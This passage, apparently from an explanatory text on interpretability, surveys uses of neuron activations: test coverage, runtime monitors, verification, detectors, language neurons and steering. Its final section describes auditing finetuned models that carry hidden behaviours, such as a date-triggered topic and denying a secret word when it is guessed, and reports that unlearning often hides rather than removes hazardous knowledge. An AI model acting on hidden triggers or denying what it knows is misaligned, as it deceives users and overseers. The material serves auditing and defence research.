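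Searching on more varied prompts can hide the problem by combining separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and looked for a single circuit. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits for the separate tasks worked badly on each other's prompts. Most of its connections came from one or both of those circuits, so it was largely two mechanisms combined. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter, then looking for a circuit for each group.

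## What are neuron states used for, and how well do they work?

Recording which neurons are on takes only one run of a model, while finding a circuit takes many, so engineers have tried to use the recordings directly. Some uses need only a correlation. For example, a neuron that is usually on when a text is harmful can help to detect harmful text, even if it has no effect on what the model writes. Other uses need causation. To make a model answer in French, for instance, we have to change neurons that affect its answers.

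### Counting the neurons that tests switch on

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, along with a testing tool called DeepXplore:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test switches on / all neurons

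DeepXplore tests several networks that do the same job. It adjusts an input to make the networks disagree and to switch on neurons that earlier tests left off. If most of the networks steer a car left and one steers it right, that one is probably wrong, so the tool can flag a likely error without anyone labeling the picture. It found thousands of errors in networks for driving, image recognition and malware detection.

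The disagreements revealed those errors, so the errors aren't evidence that high coverage makes a good set of tests. In the small network, one input, (3, 3), turns on all three neurons, which gives 100% coverage. But it produces only one of the seven possible patterns, and we learn little about the other six from the network's answer to that input.

Neuron coverage is useful only if switching on new neurons tends to expose errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure in 2020 by adding a reward for switching on more neurons to existing methods for generating difficult inputs. Higher coverage went with fewer detected errors, less natural inputs, and predictions more concentrated in a few classes. One possible reason is that a rarely used neuron may need a strange input to turn it on.

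### Warning about unfamiliar patterns

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs while the network is in use and warns if one looks unlike the training data. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor based on activation patterns:

1. Run the trained network on its training data.
2. For each class, store the on/off patterns that a layer near the output produced on correctly classified examples.
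3. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few neurons.
4. For each new input, give a warning if its pattern is not on the list for the class that the network chose.

Suppose every "yes" in the small network's training data had h1 and h2 on and h3 off. The input (5, −0.5) also gets a "yes", but it turns h2 off and h3 on. Its pattern differs from the stored one in two neurons, so the monitor gives a warning unless it is set to allow two differences. Engineers have to set this limit high enough to avoid warnings on many ordinary inputs, but not so high that hardly any input triggers one.

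A monitor like this can also miss inputs very far from the training data. In the small network, (−10, 12) and (−1000, 900) both turn on h2 alone and get a "yes". If the first was in the training data, the monitor gives no warning for the second, although h2's activation is 900 instead of 12. The monitor needs only a correlation between unfamiliar patterns and mistakes, but reducing activations to on and off can weaken that correlation.

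### Patterns as statements to prove

Formal verification means proving that a system behaves correctly on every input that a specification covers. For image classifiers, the specification is often that a small change to a known image must not change its label. Such a specification covers only known images and slightly altered versions of them.

Geng and colleagues (2023) wrote specifications in terms of neurons instead. For each class, they found the neurons that were on for nearly all training images and those that were off for nearly all, and ignored the rest. They used a verification program to prove that the model could not give certain wrong labels to any input with this partial pattern. On MNIST, the patterns they could verify covered 84% of the images.

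We can do such a proof by hand for the small network. If h1 and h2 are both off, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at most 0. Their sum is then at most 1, so h3 is off too, the score is 0, and the answer is "no". The proof covers infinitely many inputs. We couldn't prove a similar statement for inputs that turn h1 and h2 on, because they can get either answer.

A proof is stronger than a correlation because it allows no exceptions. But it only guarantees which label the network will give, and that label may be wrong. For example, if a photograph of a cat produced the verified pattern for the digit 7, the network would label it a 7.

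### Detecting harmful text and events

To detect something, a neuron only has to respond to it more often than to other things. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons in open-weight models could serve as detectors without any labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens reading.

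The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled any examples yet, such as when a new kind of misuse appears.

When some labels are available, neurons can also be good inputs for a trained detector. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns from Frozen MLLM* (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activations of models that process both pictures and text, without changing the models. It compared MLP neurons, the residual stream and the output of attention as inputs. Neurons did best on all three models and all four measures. On XD-Violence, a collection of videos with violent scenes, their average precision was 4.45 to 6.71 points higher than that of the second-best source, the residual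 stream.

Part of this advantage may arise simply because a layer usually has several times more neurons than its residual stream has entries. That doesn't make the detector less useful, but its success doesn't show that the model itself uses those neurons to recognise violence, because the detector could work just as well if the model never used them.

### How reliable is a reading?

Even a correlation can be hard to reproduce, because a neuron's response depends on which prompts the researchers choose. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to measure neurons' responses in a stated unit and with a known error. The paper studies concepts from the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code.

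A program generates the prompts. It draws the names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and logs every choice. It produces three sets:

- Set A contains real "for" loops.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a string.
- Set C is ordinary code, which shows how much each neuron normally varies.

Each neuron then gets one number:

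profile entry = (average activation on A − average activation on B) / normal spread on C

Suppose a neuron averages 1.4 on "for" loops and 0.6 on the word "for" elsewhere, and its normal spread is 0.4. Its entry is the difference divided by the spread, which is 2. Another neuron that averages 5.8 and 5.0 with a spread of 4 has an entry of only 0.2. A threshold on the raw activations would select the second neuron, although it hardly distinguishes loops from other uses of "for". Wilam measures the spread separately for each kind of token and place in the prompt because it varies with both.

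To find the error, Wilam generates the prompts twice and compares the two profiles:

distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

If the two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2, and this becomes the unit of noise. If the profiles from two stages of training have a similarity of 0.92, their distance is 0.4, or two units, which is more than a fresh set of prompts would typically cause. Wilam used this measure to follow neurons' responses over two trillion tokens of training.

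A profile has to pass two checks before anyone interprets it. In one, Wilam shuffles the labels of sets A and B, which should make the profile disappear. In the other, Wilam compares two halves of the same set instead of A and B. The real profile has to be larger than at least 95% of the results from these comparisons. Seven further checks measure how much the reading depends on things like prompt length.

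The stated error covers only some of the uncertainty. The two sets of prompts share the same basic examples and differ only in their surroundings. When Wilam changed the proportions of the logged factors, the typical profile moved by 2.34 units, so two careful studies that used different mixtures of prompts could disagree by more than the noise. Using less detailed estimates of normal spread also led to different neurons being selected.

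A profile makes a correlation more precise, but it still describes only what a neuron responds to. Because a profile identifies individual neurons, researchers can remove them to test whether they affect the output.

### Finding language neurons from how often they fire

Some neurons fire mostly in one language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) used on/off states to find these neurons, then tested what they do. In gated models, they counted a neuron as on if its gate was open, regardless of its second input.

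1. Run the model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language.
2. For each neuron, calculate the share of tokens in each language on which it is on.
3. Divide these shares by their total, so that they add up to 1, and calculate their entropy, −Σ p · ln p. Low entropy means that the neuron favours one or two languages.
4. Take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and drop those that are seldom on in any language.

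A neuron that is on for 60% of Chinese tokens, 10% of French tokens and 10% of Spanish tokens has shares of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which give an entropy of 0.74. A neuron that is on equally often in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. The last step, which sets a minimum rate, is necessary because a neuron with rates of 0.6%, 0.1% and 0.1% would also score 0.74, although it is rarely on. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron had to be on for more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

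This left about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Around 7,000 were in the second layer, and each of the last four layers had over 1,000, but layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. English had 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,200. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model needs fewer special neurons for its main language. The method would also miss English neurons if the model used them for other languages too, because they would fire on text in every language.

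To test for causation, Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. In a separate test, they raised the neurons' activations to their average for the language of the question and checked whether the model answered in that language.

| Language | Rating, intact | Rating, random neurons removed | Rating, own neurons removed | Answers in the right language, intact | Answers in the right language, neurons raised |
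|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

These neurons therefore affect the output, even though Tang and colleagues chose them only by how often they fired. This on/off count worked better for this purpose than average activation, because removing neurons chosen by average activation did more harm to other languages.

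The neurons are not entirely specific to one language, though. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating to 2.57, almost as much as removing the French neurons did. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, possibly because the two languages share characters.

### What later tests of language neurons found

The shared characters point to another explanation, which is that the neurons respond to writing systems more than to languages. To test this, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages in the Latin alphabet. They then applied Tang and colleagues' method to the original and the rewritten texts separately, and compared the neurons that it found:

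overlap = neurons in both groups / neurons in either group

The overlap was typically below 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B. Two groups of 100 neurons with an overlap of 0.3 would share about 46 neurons. The rewritten texts shared almost no neurons with English either, so the model was not processing them as English. Larger models understood the rewritten texts better, but the groups of neurons were still mostly separate. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the groups much less, which suggests that the neurons respond more to characters and words than to grammar.

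Verma and colleagues intervened on the units and found that the ones that stayed the same when the text's surface form changed mattered most for writing text. A unit that is on for one language is therefore a good sign of what the text looks like, but a weaker sign that the model needs that unit to write it.

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether strengthening language neurons improves a model's work in languages where it is weak, as it might if those neurons held the model's ability in a language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in another language with that language's neurons set to various fixed values.

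The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At best, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. Every change lowered its accuracy in Vietnamese. Training only the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. Raising the activations of language neurons can thus change which language a model writes in without making it better at tasks in that language.

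Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't truly switch it off. They chose a second group of neurons by how often each exceeded a high percentile, and set them to zero while Mistral Nemo answered questions in Vietnamese. The share of exactly correct answers stayed at 39%, but it fell to 0% when they set the neurons to their 10th percentile instead. However, setting the neurons that Tang and colleagues' method selects to zero did lower the share, from 39% to 13%. Holding a neuron at a low value on every token is also unnatural, so the fall to 0% doesn't show that the 10th percentile is a better "off".

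### Steering with neurons

Steering a model means changing its behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. This works only if those activations help cause the behaviour. A neuron adds its output vector only in certain contexts, but a researcher can add the vector in any context. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with output vectors worked about as well as methods that need training.

Removing a fact takes many more neurons. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on Shone and Dunlap's research, says that they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 test facts. After they changed the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges, also a famous Latin American writer, fits the remaining clues. Shone and Dunlap suggest that models may make some other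 false statements for the same reason, filling in something plausible when they lack a fact.

Steering a whole task raises the problem that some neurons help with it and others get in the way. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for both kinds in multiple-choice questions:

1. Take five example questions and write three versions of each, with the options in a different order. This makes it less likely that a lucky guess affects the result.
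2. Score each neuron as Dai and colleagues did for knowledge neurons, but by its effect on the probability of the right option compared with the three wrong ones.
3. Drop neurons that help with some examples and hurt with others.
4. Call the 100 neurons with the highest total scores "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad".

Li and colleagues doubled the activations of good neurons and set those of bad neurons to zero to improve a model's performance, and did the reverse to worsen it. They changed only 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of the total in the smaller models. The four tasks were finding names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions. The table shows the average percentage change in accuracy relative to the intact model.

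| Model | Change | Good neurons only | Bad neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | worsen | −42.1 | −44.6 | −51.4 |
| | improve | +14.3 | +10.8 | +16.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | worsen | −46.0 | −28.9 | −54.2 |
| | improve | +19.3 | +19.3 | +22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | worsen | −22.8 | −26.0 | −33.0 |
| | improve | +7.9 | +3.7 | +9.2 |

If Llama 2 7B started at 60% accuracy on a task, these changes would lower its accuracy to about 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, or raise it to about 70%. For comparison, Li and colleagues also changed neurons chosen only for their high activations. This had almost no effect on accuracy, so a list of the most active neurons would have been of little use for steering.

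The improvements are better evidence than the losses, because damaging a model in almost any way can lower its accuracy but would rarely raise it. The advantage of using both good and bad neurons is less certain. Li and colleagues tried eleven mixtures, from all good to all bad, and reported the best, so the combined result would look at least as good as using either kind alone, even if mixing them didn't help.

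A neuron is also "good" or "bad" only for a particular task, since the same neuron can help with one task and hinder another. Some neurons had similar effects on all four tasks, perhaps because they handle the multiple-choice format rather than the subject. When Li and colleagues excluded these, changing the remaining neurons mostly affected the task used to identify them.

### Finding what finetuning added

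Developers often finetune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can add a behaviour that users don't notice. Shone and Dunlap looked for such behaviours by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original.

新智元 reports that, to test this, the researchers collected 68 finetuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 did not. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. Others gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and denied it when someone guessed right. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor without knowing how each model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools.

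| Tools | Audits that found the right behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the direction that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points gained, and steering for the other 21. The readings helped most clearly when the model's outputs gave no sign of the behaviour. None of the auditor's test prompts mentioned 2027, so the outputs never showed an interest in Israeli food, but the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times.

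An auditor can use a neuron as a clue even if it plays only a small part in the behaviour, as long as finetuning changes neurons whose existing meanings point to the new behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning seems to reuse neurons in their old roles. If it gave them new roles, descriptions based on the original model would mislead the auditor.

The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers knew what each model was hiding, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 used that information to grade the answers. Comparing neurons also requires access to the original model. The percentages cover only the 58 models with something to find, so they don't show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model.

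Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low test score alone does not show that a model has forgotten something.
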